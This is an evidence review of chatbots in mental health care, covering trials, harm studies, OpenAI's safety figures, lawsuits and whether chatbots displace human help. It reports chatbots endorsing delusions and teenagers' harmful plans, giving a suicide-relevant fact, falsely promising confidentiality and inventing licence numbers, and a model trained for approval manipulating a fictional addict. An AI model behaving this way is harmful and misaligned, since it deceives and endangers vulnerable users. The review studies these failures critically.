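Very few studies have compared patient outcomes. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a systematic review of language models in mental health care, found 55 papers. Only four assessed effects on treatment or its outcomes, and only two of those included diagnosed patients. Two randomised trials from 2026 come closer to a direct comparison, though neither compares an unsupervised chatbot with one-to-one therapy.

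Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, divided 977 distressed Israeli university students among Kai, a chatbot that works through WhatsApp or iMessage, weekly group therapy with a clinical psychologist, and a waiting list. (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, give nearly identical results for 995 students in what appears to be the same trial.) These were the average scores before and after the 12 weeks:

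| Group | Anxiety (GAD-7) | Depression (PHQ-9) |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 → 8.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.9 → 8.9 |

Kai clearly did better than group therapy for anxiety, and still did three months later. For depression, the difference was too small to be sure of. But group therapy did no better for anxiety than being on a waiting list, so Kai was compared with a human treatment that wasn't working. The groups had about 20 members, which leaves each student about four and a half minutes of a 90-minute session. It would be much harder for Kai to do better than a therapist who sees one patient at a time.

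Students on the waiting list also improved less than people usually do without treatment. Only 7% of those who began with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more scored below 10 at the end. Israel was at war for most of the trial, which may have kept anxiety high and made a chatbot that answers at any hour unusually useful.

The other trial replaced only part of a therapist's work. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), Swedish adults were given a nine-week online course. Some got weekly written feedback on their exercises from a human, usually a psychology student near the end of clinical training. Others got feedback that an OpenAI model had drafted and a licensed psychologist had checked but never changed.

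The researchers tested whether AI feedback was "non-inferior", meaning no more than 3.3 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, a margin they chose in advance. People with AI feedback ended up 1.2 points worse on average, but the plausible range ran from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. Because that range extends past the margin, the trial didn't establish non-inferiority. It enrolled 263 people instead of the planned 480, and barely half of those who got feedback completed the final questionnaire, so it was unlikely to settle the question.

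Patients who took the course without feedback improved about as much as those who got feedback. Few of them completed the final questionnaire, so feedback may still help somewhat. But if feedback adds little, a near-tie between human and AI feedback mostly reflects the effect of the course itself.

The trial also tested whether people's preference for humans affects how much they improve. Before it began, 74% of participants found the treatment more credible when they imagined getting feedback from a human. The researchers then misled some participants about who was writing to them, and found no sign that this affected their symptoms. But many participants seem to have doubted what they were told, so this was a fairly weak test.

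### When AI therapy would count as comparable

Therabot reduced depression by about 0.8 SD more than a waiting list did, and some companies, journalists and researchers took this to mean that AI therapy might already be comparable to the human kind. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, replies that similar effect sizes aren't enough, and proposes a list of further criteria. The main ones are these, with the evidence available by late 2026:

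| Criterion | What Kabrel asks for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Range and severity | Benefit in complex and high-risk cases as well as mild ones | Mostly mild to moderate depression and anxiety |
| Risk management | Reliable detection of crises and a route to human care | Some products have clinicians on call; many don't |
| Lasting effect | Follow-up for at least 6 to 12 months | Six months from the start in Mexico; three months after treatment for Kai |
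| Direct comparison | Randomised trials against human therapy | Inconclusive for written feedback; better than large groups for anxiety |
| Ordinary patients | Recruitment through clinics, including people in crisis or unsure about treatment | Mostly volunteers who answered advertisements |
| Change beyond symptoms | Closer relationships and coming to terms with the past | Better well-being with Kai; little on the rest |

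Kabrel is rather generous to human therapy. He credits it with keeping patients engaged, although up to half drop out in some studies, and with properly blinded trials, although patients know they are seeing a therapist. He also accepts that not every patient achieves the deeper changes on his list. Still, his criteria are sensible for a clinic that wants to replace human therapy with a chatbot. He suggests that developers could instead present a chatbot as a tool for managing symptoms of a specific condition, such as mild depression, in which case it wouldn't need to match a therapist at everything.

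### What a user without a clinician still lacks

None of this changes Ana's position much. The chatbot in her example helps less than a therapist would, but it is still worth using if she would otherwise do nothing. Higher ratings for answers to message-board questions don't establish that a real chatbot would help her as much as the example assumes, or more than the workbook would.

Where professional care is scarce, the people available to help may have some of the same faults as a chatbot. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) had 12 trained peer supporters chat with a simulated client. Peer supporters offer emotional support without a professional licence. Mental health professionals who reviewed the conversations saw them miss signs of distress and give advice too early. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared chatbots with peer counsellors in single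 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). According to Scholich and colleagues, the chatbots kept closer to CBT, while the peers drifted away from it. A chatbot's habit of advising too soon is less of a disadvantage when the alternative is a peer supporter.

But a clinician does several things that don't show up in a transcript, including diagnosis. If Ana is exhausted and miserable because of an underactive thyroid, a doctor can order the blood test and prescribe the treatment, while a chatbot can only suggest that she see a doctor. Lack of knowledge isn't always the obstacle. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a test in which a language model with access to clinical guidelines chose treatments for bipolar depression about as well as experts, and made fewer poor choices than ordinary clinicians. But that was a structured task with patients who had already been diagnosed,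 whereas Ana would have to know which symptoms to mention.

Follow-up is another weakness of language models. The same review reports that the most advanced models had substantial gaps in consistency and safety, especially in tasks involving follow-up and managing a case over several exchanges. A therapist who sees Ana every week can notice that she has lost weight or stopped mentioning her sister, and can ring her if she misses an appointment. A chatbot can send reminders, but if she stops replying, it usually can't tell whether she has recovered or become much worse. A workbook is no better, but the lay counsellors in Harare did check on patients who missed a session.

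Someone also has to be responsible for the patient. A licensed therapist has trained under supervision, answers to a professional body and is expected to act if a client is in danger. Kabrel notes that a chatbot can't hold a licence, and that oversight by engineers or clinicians isn't the same as professional responsibility. Both 2026 outcome trials relied on clinicians for some of these safeguards. Licensed clinicians reviewed Kai's high-risk conversations and could contact the student directly, and a psychologist read every AI message in the Swedish trial before it went out. When Ana uses a general-purpose chatbot at home, she may get equally good replies, but she shouldn't assume that a clinician is reading them.

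## The harms reported and how often they occur

In an unsupervised conversation, nobody corrects a chatbot's bad replies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles and identifies 22 kinds of harm in the theoretical ones. These range from suicide and psychosis to the sudden shutdown of a chatbot that people rely on. Some of the 22 are things that happen to a person, such as a psychotic episode, while others are faults in what the chatbot writes, such as false statements or flattering answers, which a user may ignore.

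Researchers have mostly studied how chatbots go wrong, so there is very little evidence about how many people they harm. Of the 29 articles in the review that examined chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages, and only two looked at conversations between chatbots and real patients.

### Missed suicidal crises

People who are thinking about suicide often hint at it instead of saying so. A therapist can ask about the hint, but a chatbot may just answer the person's literal question because developers train chatbots to be helpful.

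Jared Moore and his colleagues tested how language models respond to symptoms of mental illness in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They wrote ten messages, two for each of five kinds of symptom: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. One message mentioned a lost job and then asked for a fact that a suicidal person could use. The researchers sent the messages to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, sometimes partway through a transcript of real therapy. Giving the models detailed instructions based on clinical guidelines greatly improved the replies.

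Even so, every model replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, while 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time. For suicidal thoughts, the models' rate was about 80%. In one reply to the message about the lost job, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, recommended a mental health professional and then gave the fact anyway. Five commercial chatbots offered to the public for therapy or emotional support did worse, with about half their replies appropriate, though each was tested on only ten messages.

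Chatbots do better when people are explicit about their distress. Panellists in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought that ChatGPT and Gemini respond well to such disclosures and quickly share reliable resources. Those resources probably help someone who has never heard of a crisis line, but not someone like the Czech woman whose local line had already failed her.

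Diel, Torous and colleagues note that replies get worse after several messages in the same chat, yet most tests begin a new chat. A test with one alarming message may not show how a chatbot would respond to someone who has confided in it every night for two months.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that 245 of 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German university hospital had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used one in a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 (about two in three) found it unhelpful. An unhelpful chatbot may not have caused harm, and each patient decided what counted as a crisis. The sample may also miss people who never came to the clinic because a chatbot had helped them enough. Even with these limits, the result is poor,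 because good help matters most in a crisis.

### Agreement with delusions and harmful plans

The models in Moore's study did worst with delusions. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately about 45% of the time. In one message, a person who said "I know I'm actually dead" couldn't understand why everyone was acting normally. All the models asked to hear more, but none told the person that he or she was alive. Marking these replies as inappropriate is a little strict, since a therapist might also begin by asking for more, but the therapists still did far better than the models overall.

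Sycophancy can strengthen a false belief over time. Suppose the man who suspects his neighbours asks a chatbot how to tell whether someone is watching him. It accepts his premise and lists some signs to look for. He reports finding two of them, and the next reply builds on everything he has written. He may take the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion, though it mostly repeats his own. Diel, Torous and colleagues describe a test in which models were more likely to reinforce delusions when simulated users expressed them subtly than when they stated them openly. Early psychosis is often subtle, so the chatbot may be least reliable when someone could still persuade him to see a doctor.

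It is much less certain that this causes psychosis. Six of the review's seven articles on "AI psychosis" were theoretical, and the seventh was that test with simulated users. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping and avoid friends, and so may spend all night talking to a chatbot. The long conversations could be a symptom of the psychosis, a cause of it, or both.

Chatbots can also agree with plans that have nothing to do with delusions. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots. They included ChatGPT, Gemini, several therapy apps, and companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. The first teenager was a depressed 15-year-old girl who had stopped her medication. The second was a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode, and the third a 14-year-old boy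 in trouble with the law. Each asked the chatbot to support two bad ideas:

| Teenager's plan | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Stay in her room for a month and talk to no humans | 9 |
| Drop out of school to follow a command from God | 4 |
| "Cross over" to join her AI friends in eternity | 3 |
| Go on a date with a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Take a knife to school | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

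Clark reports 19 endorsements in 60 chances, although his tables add up to 20. All ten chatbots responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence. The three that welcomed the girl's wish to "cross over" apparently didn't detect that she meant suicide. Several called her plan to shut herself away mature or bold, and some offered to write to her parents defending it.

ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one plan, while the companion app Nomi endorsed five. Clark chose the chatbots himself, praised them during the conversations and pressed them for a clear answer, though teenagers also press for the answer they want. The test therefore doesn't show how often the chatbots endorse such plans in ordinary use.

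### Replies that suit most people but not the patient

A reply can do harm even if nearly everyone would find it sensible. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that this risk comes from how language models work. A model's replies reflect how people in general write, so they usually suit a reader who interprets words as most people do. Some psychiatric patients interpret words very differently, at least while they are ill. Most people would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request for help, but someone with paranoia might read it as a threat or an instruction to die.

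The same problem affects how the model interprets what a patient writes. If someone writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do, the ordinary response is to suggest going to the police or finding a safe place to hide. That is good advice if the threat is real, but if he has untreated paranoid schizophrenia and the cartel is a delusion, it confirms the delusion.

Garcia and colleagues give three reasons why making models more truthful wouldn't be enough. Models sometimes state falsehoods whatever their developers do. One message also doesn't give a model enough information to determine whether there really is a cartel. And even a model that correctly classified the belief as false would still need a way to choose its response. Depending on the patient, a psychiatrist might acknowledge how frightening the belief is, question it gently or steer the conversation elsewhere, but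 generally wouldn't go along with the delusion.

Newer training addresses part of this problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The chatbot tells him that nothing outside him can do that, acknowledges his fear and suggests people he could talk to. That delusion is relatively easy to recognise because the belief is impossible. A belief that a cartel is making threats or that neighbours are spying is harder to judge, because these things do happen. The argument therefore still applies to plausible delusions, although it does not show how many patients chatbots mislead in this way.

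### Dependence and withdrawal from people

A chatbot is always available, can discuss the same subject indefinitely and rarely disagrees. Lonely people who use one can start to find other people demanding by comparison. If they then see less of other people, they become lonelier and have more reason to return to the chatbot.

The scoping review found 36 articles on dependence, more than on any other topic, but most measured chatbot use and loneliness or depression at a single point in time, so they can't show whether chatbot use causes these problems or results from them. One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. In an experiment with 981 people, the kind of use the researchers assigned made no significant difference, while people who chose to use the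 chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that unhappiness leads to heavy use more than the reverse, though neither rules out harm to a minority.

There are also problems with how researchers measure dependence. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% showed light to moderate dependence, a share so high that the questionnaire is probably counting ordinary regular use as dependence. Researchers adapted some of their scales from older ones for smartphone or internet addiction and devised others themselves, but they haven't checked either kind against clinicians' judgments.

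Some people become deeply attached to a companion chatbot. Researchers interviewed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, after the company closed it. The users described something like bereavement, and some tried to recreate their companion in another chatbot. A person whose only source of support is a commercial product can lose it overnight because of a business decision.

### Wrong advice, stigma and loss of privacy

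Wrong advice is the most familiar danger. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of forensic psychiatry, describes a chatbot that advised a user with an eating disorder to count calories, which is standard weight-loss advice but dangerous for someone who is already starving herself. The editorial also mentions an experiment in which a chatbot suggested a small dose of methamphetamine to a fictional recovering addict. Researchers had trained the model to win users' approval, and it learned to manipulate them.

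Models can also reproduce common prejudices against people with mental illness or alcohol dependence. Moore and colleagues gave models 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, varying the person's gender, race and education. They asked 14 questions about each description, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%, but neither did so for people with everyday troubles. Every model answered that it would be unwilling to have a person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

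Models have no families, so these answers may not show how a model would treat a user, but they are a reason to test the advice models give. If a man with schizophrenia asks whether to tell his new flatmate about his diagnosis, a model that associates schizophrenia with violence may give him a worse answer than it would give someone with depression.

Loss of privacy differs from the other harms because it can follow a conversation that went well. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, partly because the conversation feels private. The editorial cites an investigation in which chatbots on Character.ai and Meta's platforms told users their conversations were confidential, although the companies' policies allowed the companies to use what people typed for training and marketing, and to share it with third parties. Some of the chatbots also invented licence numbers. OpenAI's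 chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that the law doesn't protect conversations with ChatGPT the way it protects those with a therapist.

A mother in a custody dispute who tells a chatbot about her drinking could have her words used against her. Her alternatives aren't always safer, since search engines keep records and friends may repeat what she tells them, but a workbook kept in a drawer is much more private.

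### Whether newer models reply more safely

Moore and Clark published in 2025, and their results are best read as history. Developers change their models every few months, sometimes drastically. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5, from August and October 2025, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. These are the shares of replies that met the company's own standards:

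| Subject of the conversations | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI set the standards, wrote the tests and used software to mark most of the answers. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a large improvement was to be expected. The company also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were undesirable, so some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion.

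The improvement was probably real, and it happened in about two months. By December 2026 the October version was more than a year old. Published tests rarely cover the latest models. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average safety score of 4.89 out of 5, but the nine models tested included GPT-4o and others of about the same age. Each model answered 500 counselling questions, and two evaluators with psychiatric training rated all 4,500 answers. The average score for empathy was lower, at 4.03.

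This is the best evidence that ordinary questions usually get safe answers. But the average could still be 4.89 if one answer in 200 got the lowest possible score, and a single answer doesn't show what happens later in a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* examined 810 conversations with simulated users and found that chatbots often amplified the users' psychological vulnerabilities. The two findings are compatible, because chatbots may be safe for most questions that most people ask and still do badly in long conversations with fragile users.

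Users' own reports support this. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with diagnosed mental health conditions. More than half of those who had used language models for support found it helpful, and 9% had received a dismissive, incorrect, offensive or similar reply. That 9% leaves out a serious kind of failure, because someone whose delusion a model warmly endorses is unlikely to complain about it.

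### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI has published the largest counts of people in distress. In October 2025 it estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap somewhat. Badawi and colleagues put the number of weekly users at about 800 million, which implies that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

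These numbers don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People in distress look for somewhere to turn, so a service with 800 million users will receive many messages from suicidal people, as crisis lines do, even if it causes no harm. To find out whether the chatbot made things worse, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it, or at least how these users were doing before and after using it.

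The counts are also uncertain, because software searching for something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, and the software detects 800 of them but wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000. It would flag 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, and almost half of them would be false alarms. It would also miss 200 people in danger, perhaps because they only hinted at their plans. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially.

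So many people in crisis use ChatGPT that the quality of its replies matters a great deal. If it mishandled 1% of 1.2 million such cases a week, 12,000 people would get a bad reply at a dangerous moment. It might also be one of the largest suicide prevention services in the world if it handled these cases well.

### Medical records and lawsuits

In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter (2026) looked for evidence about people who had used chatbots for their own health, and excluded studies in which volunteers pretended to be patients. He identified three sources: incident reports, clinical trials and data from health providers.

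Health records have the advantage that a clinician has met the patient. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is about one patient in 1,400, but the rate among chatbot users could be much higher, because many of the patients had presumably never used a chatbot and clinicians seldom asked. But a patient who was already becoming delusional might have got worse anyway.

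Incident reports are mostly news stories and lawsuits. A Psychiatric Times (2025) article that lists many of them calls its own evidence "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody was monitoring the harms systematically. In one of the best-known cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. According to the forensic psychiatry editorial, his AI companion had asked him to "come home" when it should have directed him to crisis services. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, which left undecided whether the chatbot caused his death.

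Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local report from 1 December, counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and the others over damage to mental health. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Some cases concern violence against others, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

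*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced suits against the company on 14 October. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one large case than to eight independent judgments that OpenAI did wrong. In November, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

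Lawsuits can be very good evidence of how a conversation went wrong, because the plaintiffs often have the transcript, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. A family sues only if it finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and gets a lawyer, so probably only a small fraction of the cases in which a chatbot played some part reach court. A transcript full of bad replies also doesn't prove that the person would have lived without them.

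The size of ChatGPT's audience makes this especially hard to judge. WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, though the real number may well be different because users aren't a representative sample of the world's population. Many would have talked to it in their last week. If the chatbot raised the risk by just 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, far more than the lawsuits describe, and they would hardly show up in national statistics. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent as many deaths, but lawsuits wouldn't show them.

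### What a trial can rule out

Randomised trials can separate cause from coincidence, but they are too small to detect rare harm. Half of the 1,964 women in the Mexican trial, or 982, got access to the app. Suppose none of them suffered some particular harm, such as a psychotic episode. That would be reassuring, but the true risk could still be above zero. If each woman had a risk *p*, the chance that all 982 would escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 982 times. The highest risk reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

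(1 − *p*)^982 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 982, or about 1 in 330

When no cases occur among *n* people, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A trial of that size can therefore rule out a harm that affects one user in 100, but not one that affects one in 10,000. At the lower rate, the chance of seeing no cases among 982 people would be 91%. Yet if ten million people used the app, 1,000 would suffer the harm. Ruling it out would take about 30,000 treated people without a single case. An increase in suicide is even harder to rule out, because some people in both groups will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does, and the researchers would have to detect a small difference between two small numbers.

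The calculation also assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who will use the product, and often they don't. Moore and colleagues point out that the Therabot trial screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and that clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent and corrected unsafe ones. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that a clean safety record in the trial would be weak evidence that an unsupervised chatbot is safe for someone who is suicidal.

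### Harm in human therapy and without treatment

Some people also get worse in therapy with a human. In a 2016 survey by Crawford and colleagues of more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, about 5% reported lasting bad effects. The therapists in Moore's test gave inappropriate replies 7% of the time.

Going without treatment is usually riskier than therapy. In *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018), Cuijpers and colleagues pooled trials that reported how many people deteriorated. The median deterioration rate was 4% in the therapy groups and 11% in the control groups. Therapy presumably harms some of the people who get worse during it, but it prevents more deterioration than it causes.

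There are no comparable figures for general-purpose chatbots. The nearest evidence is the lower rate of severe cases in the Mexican trial, which tested a purpose-built app. The 11% figure comes from people with depression who had agreed to join a trial, so we can infer little from it about the man who suspects his neighbours.

Averages also don't capture how many people a single chatbot fault can affect at once. A careless therapist harms her own patients, perhaps a few dozen a year, and other therapists make different mistakes. When a developer releases a more sycophantic model, everyone who uses it is exposed to the same fault within days. OpenAI's October update shows that fixes can spread just as fast, if somebody notices the fault.

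## Whether chatbots replace human care or lead people to it

The fourth premise of the scarcity argument is that offering a chatbot does not worsen anyone's other options. That premise fails for a single user if she uses the chatbot in place of human help she would otherwise have sought, which is called displacement. Displacement can leave her worse off even if the chatbot's replies are all good, if a person would have helped her more. Ana might cancel an appointment, give up her place on a waiting list or never call the clinic because the chatbot seems good enough. She might also tell the chatbot her troubles at midnight and then feel no need to tell her friend the next day.

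A chatbot doesn't replace human care for someone who would otherwise have told nobody. Varadarajan (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 people who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to AI for support, and identified fear of burdening others as one reason they did so. People with this fear probably wouldn't have told their friends about the problem anyway, at least at first. But some people who hide their distress confide in someone once it becomes unbearable, and a chatbot that keeps it just bearable could delay that conversation.

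The premise can also fail for people who never use a chatbot. A health ministry that has bought an app may train fewer counsellors. Patients who find chatbots tolerable may stop complaining about waiting times, so politicians may feel less pressure to shorten them.

### How a chatbot could change people's use of therapy

Angelucci and colleagues set out the possibilities in a simple economic model. People have limited money, time and energy, and therapy takes far more of all three than an app does. Depression adds to the difficulty, because it is hard to call one clinic after another when you can barely get out of bed. An app that eases the symptoms a little may therefore make therapy manageable. It may also make therapy more useful, since someone who sleeps and concentrates better can get more out of a session. It could also reduce the shame of needing help, or teach people how to find a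 psychologist and make an appointment.

The model also allows for a drop in therapy visits that does no harm. A woman with mild distress may feel well enough after using the app that she no longer needs a therapist. She loses nothing by going less often, and the therapist has a free hour for someone else. A drop in visits is bad only if the people who stopped going still needed therapy, which a count of visits can't show.

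### Therapy visits in the Mexican trial

The best evidence on professional care comes from the Mexican trial, which offered an AI-based CBT app to a random half of 1,964 distressed women. In each survey, the researchers asked whether the women had seen a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the past 30 days. About 15% of the control group had, and access to the app raised that share by 5.2 percentage points, or 35%. The difference was 3 points after one month, 5 after two and 8 after six, though some of that growth may be due to chance. At six months, women offered the app averaged about 0.80 visits in the previous month, compared with 0.51 in the control group.

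Chance alone decided who got the app, so a difference this large almost certainly came from the offer.

The increase was concentrated among women who needed help most. It was 8 points among those who began with severe distress, 6 or 7 points among those with moderate distress, and 2 points among those with mild distress, a change that could easily be chance. Therapy visits among women with mild distress showed no sign of falling, as they should have if these women had dropped therapy because the app was enough for them.

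It's less clear why more women went. The app could connect users with therapists, but only four women used that feature. The women's own views of mental illness didn't change, and their opinion of their neighbours' views improved only slightly. After six months, women with the app knew a little more about how to find a psychologist and book an appointment. Angelucci and colleagues think more women went mainly because the app made symptoms more manageable. This explanation fits the pattern by severity, but the trial didn't test it directly.

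The 5.2 points are also a net figure. If the app had led eight women in every hundred to start therapy and three to give it up, the result would look much the same, and those three might have been much worse off. Women in the control group were waiting for the app, and some may have put off looking for a therapist in the meantime, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the result is real evidence against the fear that an app must draw people away from therapists. But the study tested one purpose-built app on women who had answered an advertisement about emotional well-being, so ChatGPT may not have the same effect.

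### What users say about their own visits

Surveys cover the general-purpose chatbots that most people use, and at first sight they are more worrying. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. Of these, 638 used AI for their mental health at least one day in a typical week, and 511 of the 638 had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked those 511 whether they had gone more or less often since they began using AI:

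| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (511 people) | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| In treatment now (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In treatment only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

People also go to therapy less often because they have finished treatment, so the first figure can't be read as the share of people whom AI drew away from therapy. Someone who started using ChatGPT in 2023 and completed treatment in 2024 would truthfully answer "less often", even if ChatGPT had nothing to do with it. That probably explains some of the high figure for former patients. Among current patients, more people increased their visits than reduced them, but this comparison is no more reliable, because it excludes anyone who quit therapy for a chatbot.

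The figure for heavy users is the most troubling and the hardest to interpret. These people used AI for their mental health every day, or for long stretches on several days a week. They may have come to rely on it and stopped going to therapy, or they may have lost their therapist when they changed jobs or ran out of money, and then spent hours with a chatbot because they had no one else. The survey can't show which came first. AI users rated human professionals about as favourably as non-users did, which gives little evidence that using AI had put them off professionals. The sample came from a commercial panel and isn't nationally representative.

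KFF's poll from early 2026 used a nationally representative sample. Of the adults who had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, 42% said they later followed up with a mental health professional. For physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider. The gap might exist because AI replaces professional care, but it might equally come from the shortage of therapists, especially since uninsured people are more likely to ask AI about their mental health. We can't tell whether 42% is high or low without knowing how many of the same people would have seen a professional without AI. Seven per cent of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to seek professional mental health care. The answer they got could determine whether they went, depending on whether it called the problem ordinary stress or suggested a doctor.

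Gallup asked people directly how AI had affected their use of care, though for health care in general. In Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said its advice had led them to skip a visit. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary. Far more used AI alongside their care, with 59% doing research before a visit and 56% after one. Some 46% said it made them more confident talking to a provider. Asking about causes is better than a bare count, but people are often poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

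The basic problem with all these surveys is that people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions* describes a survey of Saudi women in which those who used AI more had less intention of seeking professional help. The researchers, who recruited far fewer women than planned, point out that the cause may run the other way. A woman who would never see a psychologist has more reason to ask a chatbot. Self-selection can also hide cases where AI replaces care. People in greater distress are more likely both to use AI and to see a therapist, so AI users can have more therapy visits than non-users even if AI has reduced their visits.

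### Friends, family and a month with ChatGPT

People who stop confiding in their friends may lose more than people who skip a few appointments, because most people turn to friends and family first. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, about 60% named family among the places they usually turn for support, and nearly as many named friends. Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard found that people who used AI for their mental health talked more to friends and family but were no more likely to seek professional help. Some may have rehearsed difficult conversations with a chatbot first. Others may tend to discuss their troubles with everyone, including chatbots.

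McBain and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of young users had told nobody about their use of chatbots. This doesn't show that chatbots are displacing human support, because a girl can tell her best friend that she feels awful without mentioning that she also told ChatGPT.

An experiment run with OpenAI gives more reason for concern. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. (This appears to be the 981-person experiment in the scoping review of harms.) The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, they asked participants whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and participants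 could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations very probably caused most of the first group's shift towards AI and away from people. The group that could talk about anything, which is closest to ordinary use, also became keener on AI, but its interest in people didn't clearly fall more than the non-personal group's.

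People may not act on the choices they state, and after a month of personal conversations, 72% said they would still choose a human. The analysis also excluded more than half of the people who enrolled, mostly because they didn't keep up with the daily tasks or surveys, so it describes fairly committed users. But a drop of ten percentage points in four weeks is large, and nobody knows whether it would level off or continue over several years.

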